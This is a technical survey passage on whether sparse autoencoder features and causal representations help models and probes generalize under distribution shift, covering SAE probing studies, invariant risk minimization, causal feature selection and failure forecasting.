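The activations at one layer of a language model are a list of a few thousand numbers, but text involves far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In symbols,

y = Wz,

where z lists how strongly each feature is present, the columns of W are the features' directions, and y is the list of activations. If z is longer than y, many different values of z produce the same y, and no linear formula can recover z in general.

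The features can still be recovered if only a few are active at a time, but this usually takes a nonlinear method. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear methods need roughly 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, and linear methods need roughly 20,000. Both figures leave out unknown constants, but a typical model's 4,096 dimensions fall between them.

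An SAE is a small network that tries to recover z. Its encoder computes a long list of features h from the activations, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from h:

h = ReLU(W_e y + b_e) and ŷ = W_d h + b_d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is the L1 penalty used in sparse readouts, applied here to the features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features for each input. The columns of W_d are called the dictionary because they list one direction per feature. Training uses no labels, so people or other models name the features afterwards from the texts that activate them most.

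### Harmful requests in new disguises

To test whether SAE features help under a shift, researchers train one probe on y and another on h using the same labelled texts, then compare the probes on texts from a different distribution. They usually report the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

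In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test on requests with harmful intent, using a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful and harmless requests from two datasets. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply, and made some alarming prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 shifted prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new innocent wrappers, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

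A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features fitted them and worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but were distinctly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information that barely mattered for the original task but did matter after the shift. The researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on ŷ, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations y, which removes any handicap from using only a few features. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on y by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones.

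Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. The SAE may also represent misleading patterns as neatly as relevant ones, so making a probe sparse would not steer it toward the relevant ones. The red squares and blue hearts posed the same problem for disentangled encoders.

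The experiment covers one task, and the raw-activation probe did so well that SAEs had no room to beat it. The researchers had also used SAE features to clean the training data. They noticed, for example, that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed formatting differences that would have revealed the answer. Without this cleaning, the raw-activation probe might have learned some of those cues and done worse after the shift.

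Raw-activation probes don't always transfer well. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. When tested on other datasets, the probes lost much of their advantage over simpler measures, such as the probabilities of the model's most likely next words.

### Eight shifts among 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. To build an SAE probe, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted an L1-penalised linear readout to them. The main baseline was an L2-penalised readout on the raw activations.

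They also used shifted test sets for eight of the tasks. They translated the text for three, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters for three more, and used existing harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests for the last two. The raw-activation probes generally did better on the shifted texts.

In one easily traced failure, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature for exactly that. Used alone, this feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its name was accurate for the texts that people would normally use to check it, so that check would not have revealed the problem with French.

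Ng's result on L1-penalised readouts implies that SAE probes should do well when labels are scarce, if a few SAE features capture the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the training set size from 2 to 1,024 examples and found that adding SAE probes to the available methods gave no average improvement. The most likely reason is that the concept is spread over many SAE features or missing from them.

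Better SAEs have made little difference to these results so far. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new design on the same 113 datasets, without a shift, and found only a marginal improvement over older designs.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a discussion of the DeepMind results that such experiments don't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even a perfect decomposition, he argued, might not make sparse probes generalize better. He considers it a fairer test to have people choose or exclude features according to their meaning. (Researchers can also remove features to change what a model learns, but that is a different use.)

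Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of people. The model ranked eight features by relevance to the task and put those likely to be misleading last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted text by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for another task. Both gains were small compared with the drop in AUC from familiar to shifted text, and choosing features by meaning can't help much if the best available feature works only in English.

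### Where sparse features transferred better

The clearest report in favour of SAEs is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. The task was to detect personal information in text handled by the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Customer data could not be used for training, so the probes were trained only on synthetic text. The SAE probes generalized to real data much better than other probes.

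Two differences from the DeepMind study could explain this. A name or an address is more concrete than harmful intent, so one or two features may capture it, and Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes tend to do better on such tasks. Synthetic text may also contain many quirks of the program that generated it, and a probe on all the raw activations has more opportunity to learn them, which was the original argument for sparse probes. The DeepMind team had removed such cues from its data. Both explanations are guesses, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result.

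The choice of baseline can also create an apparent advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes that used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in a text. On 19.6% of datasets, these probes beat baselines that used only the last token (a word or piece of a word). That share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text. These tests did not involve distribution shift, but the same problem could affect tests that do.

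In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that a linear classifier on SAE features was more accurate on out-of-distribution images than one on the original embeddings, except with a ResNet. The paper suggests that training the SAEs on ImageNet first may have made the classes easier to learn. As with the object slots, some of the gain may therefore come from extra training on relevant images rather than sparsity.

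*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared single SAE features with linear probes at detecting whether a model can answer a question from a given text, and the results were mixed. On the original dataset, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. On other datasets, a few features matched the linear probe, and some transferred well where the probe failed. Someone with labels only from the original dataset would still have to work out which features would transfer.

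SAE features that detect toxic language can work across languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) selected features that respond to toxic English text and labelled a text toxic if any of them was active. The same features worked well in many other languages, especially in the larger model. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that classifiers trained on English features did moderately worse in other languages. So not every concept's feature is limited to English, as the "living room" feature was. But neither result shows that SAE features transfer better than raw activations, because a probe on raw activations might have transferred equally well.

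### Three features in two dimensions

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives a theoretical reason why both kinds of probe can fail on new combinations. Its simplest case has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. Two of the three pairs appear in training, and the third appears only in the test.

To see what goes wrong, call the features anger, French and legal language, and place their directions 120 degrees apart:

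- anger: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- legal language: (−0.5, −0.87)

The training texts are angry French texts and French legal texts, and the test consists of angry legal texts in English. Let a, f and l be the strengths of the three features, each between 0 and 1. The activations are then

y₁ = a − 0.5f − 0.5l and y₂ = 0.87(f − l).

Suppose a linear probe is trained to classify texts by whether a is above 0.5. The score y₁ + 0.58y₂ equals a − l. In angry French texts l is zero, so the score is a. In French legal texts a is zero, so the score is never positive. A probe that thresholds this score at 0.5 therefore makes no mistakes in training, and with enough training texts no other straight boundary does as well.

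An angry legal letter with a = 0.8 and l = 0.6 scores 0.2, so the probe labels it as not angry. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three-quarters of the angry legal texts. More training texts of the same two kinds would not help, because this boundary already fits them perfectly.

An SAE can have the same error. Each encoder unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. A unit that computes max(0, a − l) measures anger exactly on every training text but gives 0.2 for the letter. In the paper's version of this test, even an SAE trained with the true feature values failed on the missing pair.

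Sparse coding avoids the problem by dropping the encoder. It keeps the feature directions W and solves a new optimisation problem for each input:

minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

Suppose feature strengths can't be negative. The letter's activations are (0.5, −0.52). Because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts, the strengths (0.8 + c, c, 0.6 + c) reproduce these activations for any c ≥ 0. Their sum is 1.4 + 3c, so the L1 penalty is smallest at c = 0, which is the correct answer. The penalty also shrinks the values slightly, but a small λ makes this negligible. The calculation doesn't depend on which features occurred together in training.

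The features in the example overlap unusually strongly. With thousands of dimensions, directions can be nearly perpendicular, in which case an unexpected legal feature would usually change the anger score only a little. This may be why the DeepMind probe scored 0.999 on new jailbreaks despite superposition. The theory explains how a linear probe can fail, but not how often real probes do.

### The dictionary is the harder part

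Sparse coding worked in the example because we gave it the correct directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much this matters in synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features, again leaving some combinations out of training. With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the missing combinations at every size. With a dictionary learned from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, while a linear probe reached 83%. With many more features, sparse coding fell behind the linear probe because it no longer learned the right directions.

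The researchers then kept the trained SAEs' dictionaries but replaced their encoders with sparse coding. This barely improved the recovery of the true features, because many of the SAEs' directions were substantially wrong. More training data did not fix the SAEs either. In a test with 100 features, the other dictionary-learning method recovered nearly all of them from about 1,000 examples, while probes on SAE features did worse than linear probes however large the training set was.

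Other 2026 studies also suggest that SAE dictionaries are less reliable than their usual scores imply. In synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of a language model's activations. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens had probing scores close to those of one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched one of the other's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

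Explained variance can also mislead because, in some language models, a few enormous activations put nearly all the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. This probably didn't hold back the SAE probes in the two main studies of 2025, since both mainly used Gemma 2, where the effect was much milder.

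### What the test on real activations could show

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied their method to two small language models, learning the dictionary from the activations. They trained probes on eight text-classification datasets, and the table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
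| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

Sparse coding performed best in both, 0.17 points ahead of raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it also beat the SAE on all eight datasets. The method is therefore practical with a dictionary of more than 16,000 features.

However, all of these test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, so the central claim about distribution shift rests on synthetic data. The researchers could not check whether the method handles new combinations of concepts in real text, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations. They also couldn't measure whether the learned directions were correct, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model.

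### Training with masked words

SAEs can learn the wrong features when certain words keep occurring together. In a known fault called feature absorption, a feature that should respond to every word starting with S may end up responding only to short ones. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one specific feature incurs a smaller penalty than two general ones that are often active together. Under a shift, the combination may become less common, and a probe that relies on the feature will miss the other cases. One remedy is to break up these combinations during training.

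In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) trained the SAE on the language model's activations for text in which a random 30% of the tokens had been replaced with "...". On the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, this raised the average AUC of SAE probes by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B. Probes on the raw activations were still better in both models.

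Some of the gain may be unrelated to the shift, because masking also raised the Pythia SAE's score on ordinary probing tasks, from 73.5 to 75.6 at the same sparsity. The Gemma SAE's score on those tasks fell slightly, from 74.5 to 74.2, so its improvement does seem specific to shifted text. The SAEs in this test allowed only about 20 active features per token. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAEs with more active features make better probes, so a less sparse SAE might have performed closer to the raw activations.

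### Concepts missing from the SAE's training data

In the studies above, the shift affected the probe's data more than the SAE's, which usually came from a very large and varied text corpus. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a concept is missing from the SAE's own training data. They used image embeddings of ten classes and left out one, the tench (a fish).

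Combinations of features learned from the other nine classes could still partly detect a tench. The paper calls this compositional generalization, though it is more modest than what researchers had hoped for from reusable features. A person would still need to see some tench to know which combination to use.

The study also examined whether features stay inactive on inputs they shouldn't respond to. A feature responds to a whole region of the embedding space, but the training data may fill only part of it. The feature can then match a familiar concept perfectly and still respond to unfamiliar inputs that fall in the empty part. Most features stayed inactive on most unseen inputs that didn't match their concept. But SAEs that were better at excluding these inputs could be worse at detecting familiar concepts, so avoiding false positives on new data doesn't guarantee general robustness.

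### Detecting a shift is a different task

A feature that fails under a shift can still reveal the shift. The "living room" feature detects the phrase poorly in French, but a change in which features are active could alert a monitor that the text is no longer English.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build such a monitor for image classifiers. They train SAEs on several layers of a classifier and store the average feature activations for each class. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity between its feature activations and the stored average for the class the classifier predicts, then average the result over the layers. A low score marks the image as out-of-distribution.

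On images of unfamiliar kinds, the monitor's average AUC with a vision transformer was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With a ResNet-50, the scores were closer, at 0.896 and 0.893. Some of the monitor's success comes from using several layers, since a nearest-neighbour method also improved when it received raw activations from earlier layers. The monitor can flag a prediction as unreliable, but it does not correct the classifier's answer.

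SAE features can also help predict how fine-tuning will affect a language model. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) examined how supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) shifts a model's activations. The most affected 1% of SAE features accounted for a larger share of the change than the most affected 1% of raw dimensions, which makes the main changes easier to identify. The paper uses such features to predict, before any fine-tuning, how well the model will transfer to other domains. Like the monitor, this method gives a warning but doesn't improve the model's answers.

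### Are individual neurons already sparse enough?

SAEs became popular partly because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Two findings from late 2026 challenge that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November, reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

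If they are right, researchers could train sparse probes directly on neurons and avoid losing information in SAE reconstruction. The comparisons with raw activations don't settle whether this would work, because the raw-activation probes mostly read the vector that the model passes from layer to layer, whose individual entries have no special meaning. The missing experiment would test an L1-penalised probe on neurons, using the same shifted datasets as the SAE and raw-activation probes.

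Cleaner neurons would not rule out superposition, since a concept can still be spread over many neurons that each respond mainly to one thing. They would not guarantee robustness either, because a neuron that responds only to "living room" in English is clean but would fail on French text, just as the SAE feature did.

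## Causal representations: what is proved and what tests on real data show

A feature that people can interpret may still track a misleading cue. Causal representations are meant to avoid this, because causal relationships often hold under changes that break other correlations. This raises two separate questions, whether causal features help a model that already has them and whether current methods can find them.

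### Why causes make stable predictors

Suppose a hospital wants to predict the severity y of a lung disease from smoking s, a cause, and coughing c, an effect. Measured as differences from the average,

y = s + u and c = ky + v,

where s, u and v are independent normal variables with variance 1, and k is the strength of the link between disease and coughing. In the training data, k = 1. The best linear prediction from both features is then 0.5s + 0.5c, while the best prediction from smoking alone is s.

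Now the hospital starts handing out cough medicine. If the medicine stops the disease from causing any coughing, k falls to 0. If the sickest patients take the most medicine, they may cough less than the others, and k becomes negative. The table gives the mean squared error of both predictors without retraining:

| Link between disease and coughing | Smoking only | Smoking and coughing |
|---|---|---|
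| k = 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| k = 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| k = 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| k = −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The error of the smoking-only predictor is y − s = u, which doesn't involve coughing and stays the same if people start to smoke more or less. But the hospital would do better to ignore coughing only if the medicine weakens the link to below about 0.38. A new treatment that halves the effect of smoking on severity would also raise the smoking-only error to 1.25, because it changes how the target itself arises.

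As Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error among all predictors of the same form, over every possible intervention on the features. This holds if the features include all the direct causes of the target and the shift doesn't change the target's own mechanism. Because the guarantee covers only the worst case, another predictor can do much better under a mild shift.

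### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

An agent with an accurate causal model can work out what to do after an intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a converse in *Robust agents learn causal world models*: an agent that decides well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model. The model here is a graph of which variables affect which, together with the probabilities.

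Their proof recovers the model from the points where the agent's decision changes. Suppose a treatment gains one point if the patient has a disease and loses one point otherwise. An ideal doctor treats a patient if the chance of disease is above 0.5. In the usual ward 80% of patients are sick, but we don't know this. We move the doctor to wards where another therapy has already cured a known fraction p of patients, picked at random. The doctor stops treating when 0.8(1 − p) drops to 0.5, which happens at p = 0.375. From this value of p, we can calculate the original rate as 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If we repeat this in wards where everyone has had to give up smoking, we learn how smoking affects the disease. Enough such experiments reveal the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the outcome, including variables the doctor never observes.

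If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links. Its errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall, as long as the shortfall is small. The theorem excludes a few finely tuned environments and makes these assumptions:

- The agent does well after any local intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, on any variable in the environment. It must also cope with random mixtures of such interventions.
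- The best decision is not the same in every environment.
- The decision does not affect the outcome by changing the environment. This covers classification, but not a robot that moves objects around. A later result, listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the theorem to such tasks.

The agent may know which shift has occurred. That makes its task easier, so the theorem is stronger for allowing it.

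The first assumption is very demanding. An image classifier that handles new backgrounds but no other shifts falls far short of it, though Richens and Everitt expect such a system to have learned part of the causal model. The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent stores its knowledge. The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions, so the agent's network could hold that model in a fully entangled form.

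### Known causes on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help in practice, using 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a natural shift between training and test data. In the diabetes task, for example, the training and test data come from different racial groups.

The researchers used published research to sort the features of each task. Education and past smoking count as causes of diabetes. Obesity is only "arguably causal", because insulin therapy can also make people gain weight. High blood pressure is an effect. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four are causal, and adding the arguably causal ones brings the number to 17. The researchers then trained a wide range of models on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all.

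Models using all features had the highest accuracy on both familiar and new domains in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly more from familiar to new domains with causal features than with all features. Causal features made accuracy more stable only in a task on hospital deaths, where the causal model simply predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks where some features were clearly effects of the target, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new domain.

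A model with four features has less information than one with 25, so the overall accuracy gap is not very surprising. The larger drops are harder to explain this way. The researchers also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were all in a task that involved predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy on data from new schools or other unfamiliar domains. That skill is plainly a cause of the answer, so these exceptions don't support using only causal features.

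Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets contain the wrong shifts. In three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full models, many of the "causal" features, such as place of birth and race in a task on income, were the ones whose relationship with the target changed most between domains. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be that the effect of smoking changes but the cough medicine is never introduced.

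In a supporting simulation, the causal predictor predicts better once the other features' relationship with the target reverses. However, the simulation's equation gives the "non-causal" features a direct effect on the target, so it actually compares stable features with unstable ones. That is arguably the right comparison, but practitioners still have to find out which features are stable, and they evidently can't do that from a causal diagram alone.

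Hidden causes can make the relationship between a true cause and its effect unstable. Suppose air pollution also worsens the disease, nobody measures it, and in some cities the smokers live in the most polluted districts. The observed link between smoking and severity will then differ between cities, even though lungs work the same way everywhere. A patient's postcode can improve predictions by standing in for pollution, even though it doesn't cause the disease. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, attribute the advantage of using all features to such hidden confounding. With Nastl and Hardt's feature sets, their boosted trees were 69.9% accurate on new domains with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. These accuracies were 11.3, 8.1 and 8.2 points lower than on familiar domains. An earlier version, *When Shift Happens* (2025),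 also proves that generalizing well under these conditions requires learning relationships specific to each environment.

The size of shift at which causal knowledge becomes useful depends partly on what other information is available. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear predictors when a few labelled examples from the new domain are also available. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to a few candidate predictors, such as "smoking only" and "smoking and coughing", and the new examples help to choose between them. The number of examples needed grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the candidates' errors in the new domain. In the table above, Δ is 0.5 when k = 0 and 0.125 when k = 0.5, so the milder shift requires about four times as many examples. Kostin and colleagues prove that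 no method can avoid this requirement, and show that large shifts tend to make Δ large, which is when causal knowledge is most useful.

### Invariant risk minimization

We know which is the cause in the case of smoking and coughing. When we don't know the cause, we can look for a relationship that stays the same across several training environments, such as different hospitals. Peters and colleagues introduced this idea in 2016 as invariant causal prediction, which selects among measured variables. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues extended it to features that a network learns from raw data, in a method called invariant risk minimization (IRM).

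IRM trains an encoder Φ and a readout β together. If Rᵉ(Φ, β) is their average loss in environment e, the objective is to

minimise the average of Rᵉ(Φ, β) over all environments, subject to β being the best possible readout of Φ in every environment.

The constraint is meant to exclude features whose relationship with the target varies, because no single readout of them could be best everywhere. It is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice the method adds a penalty to the loss in each environment:

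λ‖∇_β Rᵉ(Φ, β)‖².

The gradient is zero when no small change to the readout would reduce the loss in that environment.

Suppose there are two hospitals, one with k = 1 and the other with k = 0.5. The best prediction from both features is 0.5s + 0.5c in the first hospital and 0.8s + 0.4c in the second, so using both violates the constraint. Smoking alone satisfies it, with a best weight of 1 in both hospitals. But coughing alone also satisfies it, with a best weight of 2/3 in both. Its errors are 0.67 and 1.33, which average 1, the same as for smoking. IRM therefore doesn't favor the cause, smoking, over coughing. A third hospital with k = 0 would rule out coughing alone, because the best weight on coughing there is zero.

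Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. In this model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, while others, the environmental features, have a relationship with it that varies between environments. The learner receives a mixture of both kinds and has unlimited data from each environment. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right one. Images probably have far more environmental features than any dataset has environments.

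The nonlinear case is worse, because some predictor nearly satisfies the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training environments, but acts like an ordinary classifier once the environment differs enough. If the environmental correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. This proves only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. But as with the impossibility theorem for unlabelled images, the objective does not favour the right solution over the wrong one. The same problem affects successors to IRM that penalise differences in loss between environments.

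### Ordinary training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cast doubt on many published gains on new domains. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing a method's settings, so their results were hard to compare. The paper introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets, nine training methods and three such rules. Under equal conditions, carefully tuned ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, matched the best published results on all the datasets. IRM was among the methods that failed to beat it consistently.

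Later results have mostly been similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods also perform about as well as ordinary training on WILDS, a collection of difficult real-world shifts, although its own method improved results on nearly all the datasets tested. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four other causal methods on the eight of their tasks that had enough training domains, and none did better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

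A recent challenger shows how much depends on the experimental set-up. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, point out that different causal structures call for different kinds of invariance. Their method, SaCRL, considers three kinds and favours the one that the data violate least. With a frozen, pretrained network underneath, it had these average accuracies in per cent on unseen domains:

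| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| OfficeHome | 56.5 | 56.1 | 59.6 |

However, the researchers chose the strength of SaCRL's penalty using accuracy on the test domain, which they couldn't measure if the domain were truly unseen. The advantage also disappeared when they trained the whole network on PACS with photographs as the unseen domain. SaCRL scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. Photographs are easy for a pretrained network, so this comparison doesn't rule out gains on drawings.

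Many of these datasets may be poor tests of causal methods. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that only one DomainBed dataset, a set of coloured digits, contains deliberate spurious correlations that reverse in the test. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024) derives a condition that useful benchmarks must meet, which is that the misleading correlations reverse or at least become weak enough. The k < 0.38 threshold in the hospital example is a special case of this condition.

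The objection explains why ordinary training does well on mild shifts, but invariance methods have also performed poorly when the correlation reverses. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then the methods did much worse than a model trained without the spurious cue. In a two-class test with coloured digits, SaCRL reached 45.2% accuracy after the link between colour and label reversed, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training, but this was still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

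### Recovering causes from images

Accuracy on a new domain is only an indirect sign that a method has found the causes. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested whether methods find them in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, using a physical device whose causes are known. The device is a light tunnel with a lamp whose red, green and blue brightness can be adjusted, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several sensors. The methods have to recover the five true factors, which are the three brightness settings and the two polarizer angles, from the camera images and sensor readings.

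The images are simple. The two polarizers dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them, and reflections at the edge of the picture show the angle of each. A network trained with labels reliably recovers all five settings, so the images contain enough information to determine them.

Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families and generated data to match its assumptions about the factors:

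- The first method uses data from separate interventions on each factor. The average correlation between its components and the true factors was 0.285, where 1 is perfect. It also tries to draw the causal graph between the factors, and its five training runs produced very different graphs.
- The second compares images with sensor readings that share some of the same causes. It recovered the lamp's colours but not the polarizer angles, although two of the sensors measure these angles almost perfectly.
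- The third, CITRIS, uses sequences and knows which factor someone changed at each step. Its components matched their intended factors with an average R² of only 0.092.

Gamella and colleagues then replaced the real device with a simulator that produces similar images without noise. The first method's correlation rose to 0.891, so its failure on real data probably comes from the noise, which its implementation assumes is absent. The other two methods did not improve substantially, so the messiness of real data can't fully explain their failures. The researchers searched widely over training settings and consulted some of the methods' developers, but they could not rule out unsuitable architectures or too little data as causes.

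The researchers set the factors themselves, so the experiment measures how well methods recover known factors from images. It doesn't test whether real causes satisfy the methods' assumptions, or measure accuracy under distribution shift. A method that succeeded here might still fail elsewhere, but failure on such a simple device is a bad sign for harder cases.

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) offers harder cases with known answers. It contains about 200,000 rendered images and 140,000 videos of people in rooms, physical experiments, robots and traffic. Its 24 scenes range from three to more than 100 causal variables, and users can adjust the data to satisfy or violate a method's assumptions. Chen and colleagues found that current methods remain difficult to apply, particularly to complex scenes.

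Even measuring success is difficult, because causes are often correlated. A component that encodes only coughing can partly predict smoking, so a good prediction doesn't prove that the component encodes smoking. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether a component still depends on a factor when all the other factors are fixed. Their score, T-MEX, counts how often the test results differ from the intended pattern. They also explain that how good a component must be depends on its use. For example, a component that stretches a factor unevenly is good enough to adjust for a confounder, but not to estimate the average effect of a treatment.

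### When the variables are already measured

Finding causes is easier when the candidates are a short list of measurements instead of millions of pixels. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses the same kind of light tunnel, but the task is to find which of 11 measured variables directly cause one infrared reading. Its method identifies the causes effectively using data from a reference environment and 19 interventions.

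Ordinary datasets rarely come with 19 clean interventions. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction on six of their tasks, and it returned any causes in only one. A classic search algorithm did so in four of 14. In one case, that algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) had somewhat more success on tasks from the same study. Its models generally included more causal features as they grew, while the number in a comparable method without the invariance test could level off.

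Another recent method drops the rule that a robust predictor should use only causes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the target's own mechanism to change, as long as at least one of its effects has a stable mechanism. Suppose that, among patients with the same smoking history, ill people cough ten times an hour on average and healthy people twice. If patients with this history at a new hospital average four coughs, the share p who are ill must satisfy

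10p + 2(1 − p) = 4,

so p = 0.25. The calculation needs no diagnoses from the new hospital, and it works even if smoking has become more or less dangerous there. On real light-tunnel data with several kinds of shift, the resulting classifier consistently beat both standard and invariance-based methods. It does need unlabelled data from the new environment, and it would fail in the hospital with the cough medicine, where the effect's own mechanism has changed.

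## Prediction studies: can internal structure forecast behaviour on unseen data?

Most of the research so far asks whether models with disentangled or sparse representations do better on unfamiliar data. A separate question is whether a model's internal structure can be used to predict its failures. Structure could be a useful warning sign even if it has no effect on reliability. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov et al., 2026) compares such signs to cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease well before anyone had worked out the biology behind the link. Similarly, additive embeddings might be a good predictor of accuracy in vision models, although the correlation is weak evidence that they cause it.

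Internal structure can be a warning sign without being legible. People can learn something about what the model computes from legible structure, such as a traceable circuit or a feature with a clear meaning. Other structure is only measurable. A program can compute a number from the model's activations that may track later failures, even though nobody can tell from that number what the model is doing.

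### What a forecast has to beat

The simplest forecast ranks models by their accuracy on test data from the training distribution. This takes almost no effort, but it can't distinguish between models with the same score.

Other forecasts use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar images. A method called average thresholded confidence finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If only 70% of the new images exceed it, the method predicts 70% accuracy. The method needs images from the new distribution but not their labels, and it goes wrong when the model is confidently mistaken.

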